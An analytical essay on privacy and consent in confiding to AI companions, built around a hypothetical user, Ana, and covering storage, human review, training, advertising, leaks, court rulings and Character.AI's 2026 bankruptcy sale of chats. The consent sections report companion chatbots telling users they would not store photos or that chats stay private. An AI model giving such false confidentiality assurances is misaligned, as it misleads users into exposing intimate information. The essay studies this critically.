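The strongest argument against the claim that chatbots are worse is that passive tracking covers more people, works continuously and doesn't require them to say anything. Meta says that 3.5 billion people use its apps and services every day, and it also uses its Pixel to track what people do on other websites. By comparison, the surveys described earlier indicate that perhaps a tenth to a sixth of American adults have told a chatbot something they kept from other people.

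In the invented numbers from Ana's case, 20 of 1,000 women had miscarried, and the single pause picked out 8 of them. If a tenth of the 20 told a chatbot, its operator would know about only 2. Tracking would find four times as many, but it would also wrongly pick out 39 women who hadn't miscarried, and the tracking data would include nothing about guilt or about Mark.

Whether tracking or chatbots pose the greater threat depends on what someone wants to do with the information. Tracking is the greater threat where a weak guess about many people is enough. An advertiser, for example, can make money from a list on which most of the names are wrong, since showing an ad to the wrong woman costs very little. But a blackmailer or a vindictive former partner has to be right about one particular woman. Chatbots are the greater threat to people who have confided in them, because a woman's own account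 of what she did and whom she hasn't told would be far more useful for this purpose than a guess.

One advantage of chatbots is that it is easier to avoid telling them a secret than to avoid ever pausing over a post, though people with nobody else to tell lose something by staying silent. Tracking may also become more accurate, as language models make it cheaper to interpret behaviour that once required specialists. Chen and colleagues' method cost 223 times less than having people study the ads. Better models might become nearly certain from Ana's clicks that she had miscarried, but they could not learn about the box from those clicks.

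## Whether users have consented, and to whom they think they are speaking

When Ana told her AI companion about the miscarriage, she was typing to a character with a name and a kind manner, but the company that runs the character also received what she wrote. Whether she consented to that depends on what she knew about the company and how much a person must know for consent to count.

The communication researcher Philipp Masur distinguishes between horizontal privacy, or privacy from other people, and vertical privacy, or privacy from companies and other institutions. On a social network the two are easy to tell apart, because a user's friends read her posts and the company runs the site. On a companion app, as Chiu and Foote point out, the conversational partner is part of the company's product. Horizontal privacy then means privacy from the character.

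Users often feel safe in this horizontal sense. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees said of Replika that there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". But a vertical failure can also expose users' conversations to people they know. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, and 11 of them feared that their conversations would be exposed, especially to people they knew. If Ana's conversations leaked, the worst result might be that Mark read them.

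### Three accounts of one confession

Many privacy researchers describe a decision like Ana's as a privacy calculus, which applies the weighing of gains and losses described earlier to the risk of a leak. If B is the benefit of speaking, L is the loss she would suffer if the secret got out, and p is the chance of that happening, she speaks when

B > p × L

Suppose the relief of telling someone is worth 10 to her, and Mark finding out would harm her by 500 on the same scale. She should speak if she thinks the chance of him finding out is below 2%. She would feel the relief tonight, but she has almost no way of estimating that chance, which depends on the company's security, its staff and its future owners.

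People's behaviour fits the calculus only loosely. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) varied how humanlike a chatbot seemed and observed what 222 people actually told it. People with more privacy concerns disclosed less, as the calculus predicts, but this tendency was weaker when the information was highly sensitive. That is surprising, since a leak would then do the most harm. Perhaps the benefit of telling also rises with sensitivity. Trust in the chatbot didn't necessarily lead people to disclose, and the humanlike design could make the chatbot feel socially closer but also uncanny.

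Even if the calculus described people perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the company had treated Ana fairly, because someone can weigh the benefits and risks of a choice and still be wronged, as a person who pays a blackmailer is.

Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management gives the listener a larger role. People feel that they own their private information, and anyone they confide in becomes a co-owner. If Ana told her sister about the box, they would work out rules, perhaps that their mother could know but Mark couldn't. If her sister told Mark anyway, Petronio would call the result turbulence, and the sisters would have to renegotiate the rules.

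A companion can produce the sentence "I'd never tell anyone", but the company controls the record, and the only rules it has agreed with the user are its terms of service. Chiu and Foote call this "simulated co-ownership". One of their interviewees was happy for the companion to share their conversations with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", as if the choice were the companion's.

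A woman in Ma and colleagues' study went further in treating her AI partner as a co-owner of their conversations. After posting intimate exchanges online without asking its permission, she felt so guilty that she cried, deleted the posts and confessed to the chatbot, which replied that some things should stay private because they were "sacred". But the chatbot could not control what the company did with the same conversations.

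In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the rule under which it is shared. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who passes a patient's medical information to a stranger. The patient was right to tell the doctor, but the doctor broke the rule of confidentiality.

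The rule for Ana's companion is harder to identify because it isn't clear what setting she is in. Among friends, almost any commercial use of her confession would be a betrayal. In ordinary consumer software, companies routinely study what users type to improve the product. An app may advertise itself as a friend while its terms of service describe ordinary consumer software. For new cases, Nissenbaum compares the flow of information with established norms, then considers how it affects people's interests and the purposes of the setting. Using Ana's words to make the companion a better listener might pass this test, but using them to sell her something probably wouldn't.

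*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that people care a lot about who receives their information and why, though contextual integrity implies that they should. The researchers showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each, in which an organisation received their conversations. They randomly varied seven details, including whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company and whether the purpose was research or advertising. Only three detectably affected how appropriate people found the sharing: whether the users had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying information.

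With 9,000 judgements, a large effect of recipient or purpose would probably have shown up. But every scenario involved giving conversations to an outside organisation, and people may object to that whichever organisation receives them. Monteiro and colleagues included the company people already knew they were dealing with, and found that people were much less comfortable with advertisers using a chatbot's inferences than with the chatbot company using them to improve conversations. Tran and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that Ana would be indifferent to whether a friend or a company received her confession in the first place.

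### The argument that consent is defective

All three accounts leave room for the objection that companion users never really agreed to tell a company anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. To consent to disclosing something, a person has to know who will receive it.
2. A companion's design presents a character as the recipient.
3. The real recipient is a company.
4. Therefore, the user's consent is defective.

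The first premise is too strong. A patient can consent to telling a nurse about her drinking without knowing which hospital staff will read the notes. But she does need to know roughly what kind of recipient she is telling. If the nurse turned out to be an insurance investigator in disguise, few people would say the patient had agreed to tell the insurer.

People disagree about how serious a deception has to be to invalidate consent. *Commonsense Consent*, by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, compared lies about what a thing is with lies about the terms of a deal. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which repeated the study with language models in place of human participants, describes one of her experiments. A clerk either sells a customer a camera after claiming it is a bicycle, or describes the product truthfully but lies about the reward points it will earn, which the customer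 cares about. Sommers found that people tended to think a customer could consent despite a lie about the terms, but not despite a lie about what the product was. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, writing about sexual consent, set a stricter standard, under which deceiving someone about any deal-breaker invalidates their consent.

Suppose Ana knows she is using a company's software but wrongly thinks its staff can never read what she types. Her mistake resembles the one about reward points, so based on Sommers's findings, most people would probably say she consented. But by Dougherty's standard, she did not consent if the company misled her and she would have kept quiet had she known staff could read her messages.

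The second premise is partly true. Users see the character, and it sometimes reassures them about privacy. A woman in Ma and colleagues' study told her AI partner that she wanted to send a photo of herself but was worried about privacy. It replied, "You don't need to worry. I won't store it", and she sent the photo. The chatbot couldn't guarantee this, because storage depends on the company's systems. But the character doesn't always encourage disclosure. Another participant stopped sending pictures of his face because his AI partner objected to them.

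*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on informed consent and social robots, draws on the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between deceiving people about the world and deceiving them about the robot itself. He divides the second kind into robots that seem to have a capacity they lack and robots that hide one they have, and considers hiding a capacity worse. A companion that seems to care about Ana deceives her in the first of these ways. If its manner also hides that it is recording her for someone else, it deceives her in both ways, and the hidden recording matters more for her consent.

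Most users seem to recognize that a chatbot's empathy is simulated, but it can still lead them to disclose more. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Almost all regarded the empathy as a programmed imitation, and almost all said they shared more when they perceived it. One participant could tell ChatGPT more because it was "a computer program" and there was no one to be embarrassed in front of.

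A chatbot's warmth can mislead users about the company behind it, even when they know they are talking to a machine. A few of Cao and colleagues' participants took empathy as a sign of better data protection. One reasoned that the makers of an emotional support chatbot would prioritize security, so he expected to share more personal details with it than with ChatGPT. He knew the chatbot wasn't a person, but he may have been wrong to treat its warm manner as evidence about the company's security policy.

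One could object to the third premise that a company doesn't receive a secret the way a person does. Register and colleagues call it weak access when a system merely acquires information, and strong access when someone perceives or understands it. If Ana's words are stored on a server and nobody reads them, the company has only weak access. Register and colleagues think this could even be an advantage. If AI systems can't understand what people tell them, and companies keep the information secure, a chatbot could offer "accessless" therapy, which no human therapist could.

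Not every stored message should be described as overheard, but an employee, a court or a new owner may still open the file years later. Software can also use information against someone without anybody reading it, for instance by rejecting her mortgage application. The company may not be the only other party involved. On some platforms in Ma and colleagues' study, other users had created the characters and could withdraw or sell them, and moderators sometimes joined group conversations unannounced.

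Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that users believe what the design presents. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### What users know

Chiu and Foote's interviewees knew that a company was involved. One said it was "mostly the company behind it" that raised privacy concerns. Several used false names, and others withheld photographs or government identity numbers. Some trusted the company, and some thought their data was unimportant. Several worried less about the company misusing their conversations than about it losing them, because the companion would then forget the user.

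These people had agreed to long interviews about companion apps, and many came from a Replika forum, so they may have thought about privacy more than most. Even so, one felt free to share any text because it couldn't "really be traced back to me", unlike a picture of a face. But a detailed story can also identify someone. Ana could leave out her surname, but anyone who knew her would recognise Mark, the box and the date.

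Surveys suggest that people know much less about what companies do with conversations. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 regular chatbot users in the UK. They asked what people had done to protect their privacy and what they thought common settings, shown in mock-ups, did.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Had opted out of having their data used to train models | 7% |
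| Knew they could opt out | 29% |
| Had heard that developers' staff may read chats | 40% |
| Thought this was possible | 91% |
| Thought opting out would also remove what a model had already learned from their data | 36% |
| Expected deleted chats to be gone for good within days | 88% |

The last two beliefs are too optimistic. Opting out affects future training, and companies have no practical way to remove one person's data from a trained model. OpenAI normally kept deleted chats for 30 days.

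Ignorance doesn't fully explain the low opt-out rate, because about three quarters of the people who knew about the setting hadn't used it. Training was also the practice that worried people least, with 74% not at all or only slightly concerned. They may have been right not to mind, but some of them thought they could remove their data from the model later, which might reasonably have made them worry less.

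The evidence from the United States is similar. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 chatbot users and found that they seldom read privacy policies and were most reluctant to share details such as Social Security and credit card numbers. The problem is older than chatbots. In survey research by Joseph Turow, cited in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy wouldn't share their information with other companies.

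The original argument therefore fails for most adults, because they know a company is there. A more convincing version is that people need to know roughly what the recipient may do with the information, and that many don't. As one of Malki and colleagues' participants put it, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

People consent to many things they understand poorly. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing how the surgeon will do it, but the surgeon has to explain the main risks in words the patient can follow and has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest. A user who agrees to terms of service usually has neither protection. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) proposes that the machine talk the user through examples before asking for consent, which is closer to the surgeon's explanation.

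### Consent that comes too early

Consent at sign-up also comes long before the most intimate disclosures. Ma and colleagues divided relationships with AI partners into stages of exploration, growing intimacy and, for some, a break-up. Sixteen of their 17 participants had begun out of curiosity, and only one had set out to date an AI. A married woman was looking for workout advice when she started using ChatGPT and agreed to any terms. She went on to discuss her unhappy marriage with it, then bought rings and held a wedding ceremony.

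All 17 users became more open as they grew attached. When the relationship ended, many wanted to preserve it in screenshots or exported conversations, so they had little reason to delete anything. A rule that required consent only once and relied on people to withdraw it later would work badly for these users.

Some users nevertheless made a choice that is hard to dismiss as uninformed. One participant believed that she could have either privacy or her AI partner, and said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day." She may have overestimated the partner, but she recognized the trade-off and accepted it. Anyone who calls her consent defective would have to object to the terms she was offered. A company could perhaps have offered her the companion with more privacy.

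Other people know the risk but lose sight of it while they talk. One of Cao and colleagues' participants said that an empathic chatbot leads people to let down their guard and share identifying information "without even knowing it". A few participants used text instead of voice because they found it too easy to get absorbed in a spoken conversation. Forgetting a risk doesn't normally cancel consent. If Ana knows her phone is on speaker and forgets, the people in the room haven't wronged her by hearing, unless one of them worked to make her forget. To the extent that a company designs a character to make users forget the risk, it has a weaker claim to rely on what they knew when they signed up.

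Consent can also mean little when people think refusing is pointless. One participant in Malki and colleagues' study said that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Someone who believes this may click "agree" without consenting to anything specific.

Ana can consent only for herself, but her confession also contains facts about Mark, who doesn't know the conversation took place. Some users try to protect other people by inventing names for friends or covering their faces in photographs. Children's consent is weaker still. One of Ma and colleagues' participants began her relationship with an AI as a minor, on a platform that didn't check her age.

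### Willing disclosure and manipulation

Register and colleagues consider what happens to privacy without first deciding who has violated whose rights. They argue that conversational AI may diminish privacy directly, if the system itself counts as an observer, and indirectly, by passing information about users to companies and other people. Both threats grow when people treat the system as a friend, because they then tell it more. Register and colleagues assess the effects on eight things that privacy protects, including autonomy, relationships, self-expression and safety from institutions.

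People may disclose willingly or because they were manipulated, for example by "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users into choices that may not serve them. They exercise more control when they disclose willingly. But in both cases they may lose control of what they shared afterwards, so even an entirely voluntary disclosure can leave them exposed.

The paper's claim that an AI system could itself be an observer depends on whether such systems can understand information or have experiences, which is disputed. The second threat doesn't depend on this and is much easier to establish. The paper also cites evidence against its prediction that people will disclose more to humanlike systems, since some people are uncomfortable with such systems and hold back. It calls its predictions tentative for this reason.

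The most typical disclosures are also hard to classify as willing or manipulated. Suppose a companion replies to Ana, "That sounds so lonely. Does anyone else know?" and she tells it about Mark. Nobody forced her or lied to her. The question may have prompted the disclosure, but that alone doesn't make it manipulation.

### When it is legitimate to draw someone out

A therapist, a friend, a market researcher or a confidence trickster could all ask Ana "Does anyone else know?" and get the same answer. They would differ in why they ask, whether they have to keep the answer to themselves, and what they gain from hearing it.

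| Listener | Purpose | Duty of confidence | Gain from the telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | To help her | Professional and often legal, with exceptions for serious danger | A fee for the session, whatever she reveals |
| Good friend | Concern for her | Informal, but real | Perhaps closeness |
| Market researcher | To inform a client | Whatever the researcher promised | Payment for useful answers |
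| Confidence trickster | To exploit her | None that he respects | Money or power over her |

A listener can legitimately gain from what someone discloses. The market researcher earns a living from it, but says so beforehand, so Ana can decide whether the payment is worth it. A listener can also be legitimate without a formal duty, since friends have none. But a friend has a reputation to lose, and Ana is often keeping the friend's secrets too.

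Even with a duty of confidence, a therapist who charges by the session has a reason to keep a patient talking for years. The profession therefore requires therapists to act in the patient's interest and lets other people hold them to it. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), the confidentiality protections that cover disclosures to licensed clinicians don't apply to chatbots. Some legal scholars have proposed imposing similar duties on chatbot companies.

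Researchers can sometimes acceptably hide their purpose, although doing so is what most clearly separates a trickster from a researcher. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot called Day conversational strategies that they hid from participants. They told participants beforehand that the chatbot would mimic human behaviour and that researchers might analyse the conversations. Afterwards they revealed the strategies and let everyone choose whether to withdraw. Users of commercial companions don't normally get such an explanation.

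A companion tuned for engagement resembles several of these listeners. It talks like a friend, but the company behind it may gain from the conversation as a market researcher would, without having explained this at the time. It doesn't have a therapist's duty and, unlike a friend, has no secrets of its own to confide. Comparing it to a trickster is usually unfair, because nobody at the company has to wish Ana harm or even want to know about her marriage.

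A practical test is whether the listener could tell Ana why they asked without making her regret her answer. The therapist could say that she seemed to be carrying the guilt alone. The researcher could name the client. The trickster would lose his victim if he told the truth. A company could say that its software chose the question because it was likely to get a reply. Ana might not mind if the question had been about her favourite film, but she would have good reason to mind if it had led her to talk about the box.

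## Where the record goes, from training data to a bankruptcy sale

After Ana closes the app, her words about the miscarriage stay in the company's database, usually with the time and her IP address. If the companion has memory, its notes may include something like "had a miscarriage, hasn't told Mark". Safety software may also have scored the conversation for signs of danger. Ana may be able to delete the conversation without deleting the notes or the score. The company can use these records, lose control of them, hand them to a court or sell them.

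### Storage

Companies have to store conversations to offer memory and a chat history, and many users want both. Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

OpenAI usually removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but it can keep them longer for legal or security reasons. In 2025, The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they thought deleted conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May, a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep output data that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts, and OpenAI had to keep saving new data until 26 September. Someone who deleted a confession that June probably expected it to be gone by August, but OpenAI still had it because of a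 lawsuit unrelated to her.

### Human review

Nobody reads most conversations, but companies have employees or contractors read some of them to rate replies, check safety filters or investigate abuse. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors rating conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and explicit photographs. Some of the users had been talking to the AI as a friend or lover. Meta said it had strict rules about who could see personal data.

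Google warns users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It separates reviewed conversations from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes her own copy. This separation gives much less protection to someone who told the chatbot her life story than to someone who asked for a recipe, because the life story itself can identify her.

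Reading conversations can also protect people. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia after its systems flagged their conversations about violence, but it decided the threat wasn't imminent enough to report to the police. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Cases like this give companies a strong reason to read and report more conversations, which would reduce privacy for everyone else who shares dark thoughts with a chatbot but means no harm.

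### Model training

A company that trains a model on conversations typically selects some, filters out obvious identifiers and turns the remaining text into training examples. The model doesn't keep a copy of each conversation as a database does. Models can memorise passages, especially ones repeated often in the training data, but they are unlikely to reproduce word for word a confession that appears only once.

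Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train Claude on consumers' conversations. It then asked users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their conversations for up to five years. If they refuse, it keeps them for 30 days. It leaves deleted conversations out of future training. The default matters because few of the chatbot users Malki and colleagues surveyed had opted out of training.

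Anthropic has separate rules for conversations that break its usage policy. It can keep these conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matches advertisements to the subject of the conversation and can also draw on earlier chats if the user allows personalisation. At launch OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would get only totals, such as the number of clicks, not the conversations. It also said it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

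These rules could have been looser, but an advertiser can still learn something from a click. Suppose a self-storage company's advertisement appears mainly beside conversations about moving out after a separation. Anyone who clicks on it has probably been discussing a separation. OpenAI has told the company nothing about that person, who may not realise that clicking revealed anything.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, argued in the New York Times that people had been so candid with ChatGPT partly because they believed it had no ulterior motive. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but worried that pressure might lead later ones to break them. Advertising income also rises with use, which gives a company a new reason to tune for engagement. Anthropic said in the same month that it would keep Claude free of advertisements, while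 Meta already uses people's chats with its AI to choose which advertisements to show them.

### Leaks

In 2025 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who knew its address. It exposed more than 43 million messages, roughly 100 per user, and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users. Much of the material was sexual. The data included IP addresses and device identifiers but no names or email addresses, so a stranger would have needed another leaked database, or clues in the messages, to identify a user. The developer closed the server after Cybernews reported it. It is unclear whether anyone else had copied the data before then.

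Small companion apps probably carry the greatest risk of this kind, because a two-person company can collect confessions as easily as a large one but is less likely to employ anyone to secure them. Large providers don't promise perfect security either. OpenAI warns in its privacy policy that no transmission over the internet is ever fully secure.

People also expose conversations by accident. In the summer of 2025, some ChatGPT users who shared conversations by link ticked a box that made them discoverable, and the conversations turned up in Google searches. OpenAI withdrew the option within days of the first reports.

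### Courts and the police

The publishers suing OpenAI wanted to examine conversations as well as preserve them. In January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case. OpenAI has found that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection. If the same share applied to the sample, it would include about 380,000 such conversations. None of those users was a party to the case, though few are likely to be harmed, because the lawyers are looking for copied news articles and must keep the material confidential.

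Police and prosecutors are more likely to want a particular person's conversations. OpenAI says it gives American authorities the content of conversations only in response to a search warrant or its equivalent. In a civil case, such as a divorce, the other side would normally demand the conversations from the user herself.

She might hope that a court would treat them like talks with a lawyer or therapist, which legal privilege often keeps out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, a businessman facing fraud charges had used Claude to write about his possible defences. Agents found what he wrote on devices they seized from him, and Anthropic had disclosed nothing. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the documents weren't privileged, because Claude isn't a lawyer and the businessman had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under a privacy policy that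 allows Anthropic to disclose data to the authorities.

A Michigan court was more protective in the same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT to prepare it, and her former employer demanded the material. The magistrate judge denied the demand under the work-product rule, which protects preparation for a lawsuit. He reasoned that typing something into ChatGPT doesn't disclose it to an opponent.

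The Michigan decision would not help Ana much, because she wasn't preparing for a lawsuit. American federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy, but it covers licensed professionals. By Rakoff's reasoning, a companion would not qualify because, like Claude in his case, it has no licence. Neither ruling binds other courts or concerned a companion, so it is still unsettled whether conversations with one could be privileged.

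### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Many privacy policies allow a company to pass personal data to whoever takes over its business. OpenAI's policy, for example, mentions mergers, reorganisations and bankruptcy. These clauses attract little attention while a company is healthy, but they became important to Character.AI's users in October 2026.

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October, according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling what it owns. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It also faced lawsuits and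 state investigations over harm to children.

Character.AI's records covered more than 21.6 million American accounts. The states took that number from a Kentucky complaint based on the company's own data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026) reports that users had declared an age under 18 on about 2.1 million of the accounts. The number of people is uncertain because one person can have several accounts, and the number of children is also uncertain because a child can enter a false date of birth.

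Some of the conversations are about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, including some with characters that presented themselves as therapists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company also holds IP addresses, location-related metadata and internal risk scores for users it had flagged. The risk scores could be damaging on their own, because someone who obtained them could find the users who seemed suicidal without reading two years of conversations.

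### Whether the company could sell what it had promised not to

American bankruptcy law has had a rule for this situation since 2005. Congress added it after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer data that it had promised never to share. If a company has told customers that it won't transfer their personally identifiable information to outsiders, it can sell that information in bankruptcy in only two circumstances:

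1. The sale is consistent with the privacy policy.
2. An official called a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and after a hearing the court approves the sale, having considered the circumstances and found no showing that it would break other laws.

In the dispute over Character.AI, the company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, which would satisfy the first condition (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The attorneys general pointed to a line in the same policy, "we do not sell personal information" (quoted from California's press release in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). The United States Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over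 potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026).

A company that says "we do not sell" user data can mean that it doesn't trade the data for money in the ordinary course of business, and still reserve the right to pass all of it to a new owner. Most users would not look for the clause reserving that right, though a lawyer would.

Users were more likely to read what the characters told them. The Trustee's filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot that offered "a safe, confidential space" and told a user it would share nothing without permission. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a similar reply from the states' October notice, which two consumer groups got when testing a therapist character, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Assurances from a chatbot may not count as a privacy policy under the bankruptcy rule, but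 they are good evidence of what some users had reason to believe when they confided.

Reports about the ombudsman seem to conflict because the court's position changed. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider appointing one but didn't require it, according to early coverage by the legal news service MLex. By 18 November, the court had ordered an appointment and the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement for Oregon's attorney general. Thompson's role is only to advise the court. North Carolina's attorney general said the ombudsman would report on privacy problems and possible protections before any assets were sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

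### The bidder and the contract

The company sold its assets in two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology. On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the "stalking horse" bidder for the app, meaning that its early offer would set a minimum for the auction. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. It would receive $350,000 if the company sold the app to someone else.

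Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day. The company asked the court to let it keep its financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. Press reports after the auction named the backer as Octave Fund I. Investors often set up a new company for a purchase, so its recent creation was not improper. But for more than two weeks, users and the public could not look up who might soon own the conversations or how that owner had treated personal data before.

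*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the contract signed on 16 November. The deal depended on a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to free the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale, and could not impose obligations the buyer had not accepted.

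In the contract, Character Technologies made several statements to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. Their main use was to let the buyer walk away if they proved false, and they expired when the sale closed. Users could not have relied on these statements anyway. A more serious problem for users was that the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale.

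The states had asked for such commitments in October, when they set nine conditions for any purchaser, such as honouring users' existing opt-outs. The standard contract that the company filed on 5 November included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

### The states' objection

In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the sale on these terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that were sensitive or written by minors. They also argued that nobody should take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require. These arguments concern the bankruptcy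 rule's second condition, under which the court can't approve a sale if someone shows that it would break another law.

Duncan (2026) goes further in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a press release from Oregon's attorney general, and says that a buyer would have no obligation to honour requests to delete data. That fairly describes the contract but probably overstates the law. Oregon, California and many other states give people a right to have companies delete their data, and a new owner would ordinarily have to respect it. The states may have feared that a court order transferring the data free of other claims would let a buyer argue that it had no such duty.

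The Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising firms and data brokers could also exploit the conversations, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). The original bid did include the company's accounts with advertising networks, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). An app that shows advertisements needs such accounts, so including them doesn't show that the buyer planned to target people based on their confessions. But the buyer would own both the conversations and a way to make money from them.

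Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models, because the company might have used data it had no right to collect. Regulators have occasionally made companies delete models for this reason. The Federal Trade Commission did so in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial-recognition software on users' pictures. The argument also applies to Character.AI if it trained its models on conversations with children, because the buyer would acquire whatever the models had learned even if it never received the conversations.

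### The auction

The auction took place on 1 December. According to the company's announcement the next day, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". Press reports put the cash at $24.7 million, so more than $7 million of the bid took other forms. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a rival, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration and can buy the platform if the winning deal fails. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The licence covers code for training and safety but no user data.

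The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and that user information was moving with it so people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said the new owner was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, and that no accounts or associated data of users under 18 would be transferred.

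If the final terms match this statement, the states have won much of what they asked for on children, but two groups could still fall outside the exclusion. A fourteen-year-old who signed up as an adult is listed as an adult in the company's records, unless its age checks identified her as a minor. And someone who confided in a character at sixteen may be nineteen now. The states objected to the sale of anything users wrote as minors, while the company's statement refers to the accounts of under-18 users, which could mean only people who are still under 18. The company also didn't announce what would happen to the excluded records. They could remain with the bankrupt company for some time, since it may have to preserve evidence for the lawsuits against it.

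Both sales still needed court approval after the auction and had not received it by 6 December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around 31 December.

### Intimate records as assets

The main claims about the sale differ a good deal in how well established they are:

| Claim | Basis | Standing on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| The company held chats from over 21 million US accounts | Company records cited by the states | Well supported |
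| Adults' chats will pass to the buyer | The company's announcement | Confirmed by the company, subject to court approval |
| Chatbots told users that their chats were confidential | Replies quoted by the Trustee and the states | Well supported, but not how often it happened |
| Chatbots drew children into sexual conversations | The attorneys general | Alleged |
| The sale would break state law | The states' objection | Undecided |
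| Advertisers or data brokers will exploit the chats | A warning from the Consumer Federation of America | A prediction |

The price gives a rough idea of what a buyer will pay for such records. A bid of $32 million comes to about $1.64 for each of the roughly 19.5 million American accounts not declared as minors'. The bid also paid for the brand, the apps, the models and accounts in other countries, so the buyer valued the average user's conversations at less than that, unless it saw the rest of the business as a burden, which is possible given its losses. Disney was willing to pay $20 million for a licence without any user data, which also suggests that much of the company's value lay outside those records.

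A low price is little comfort to users, because it reflects what the buyer expects to earn from an average account, while exposure could do enormous harm to particular people. A buyer who pays $1.64 for a record also has little reason to spend much on protecting it, except to avoid lawsuits and keep customers.

The company's argument about continuity has merit. Replika users grieved when an update changed their companions, and many Character.AI users would be at least as upset to lose theirs. Transferring the history helps someone who talks to the same character every evening, and deleting it to protect her privacy could hurt her more than the sale would.

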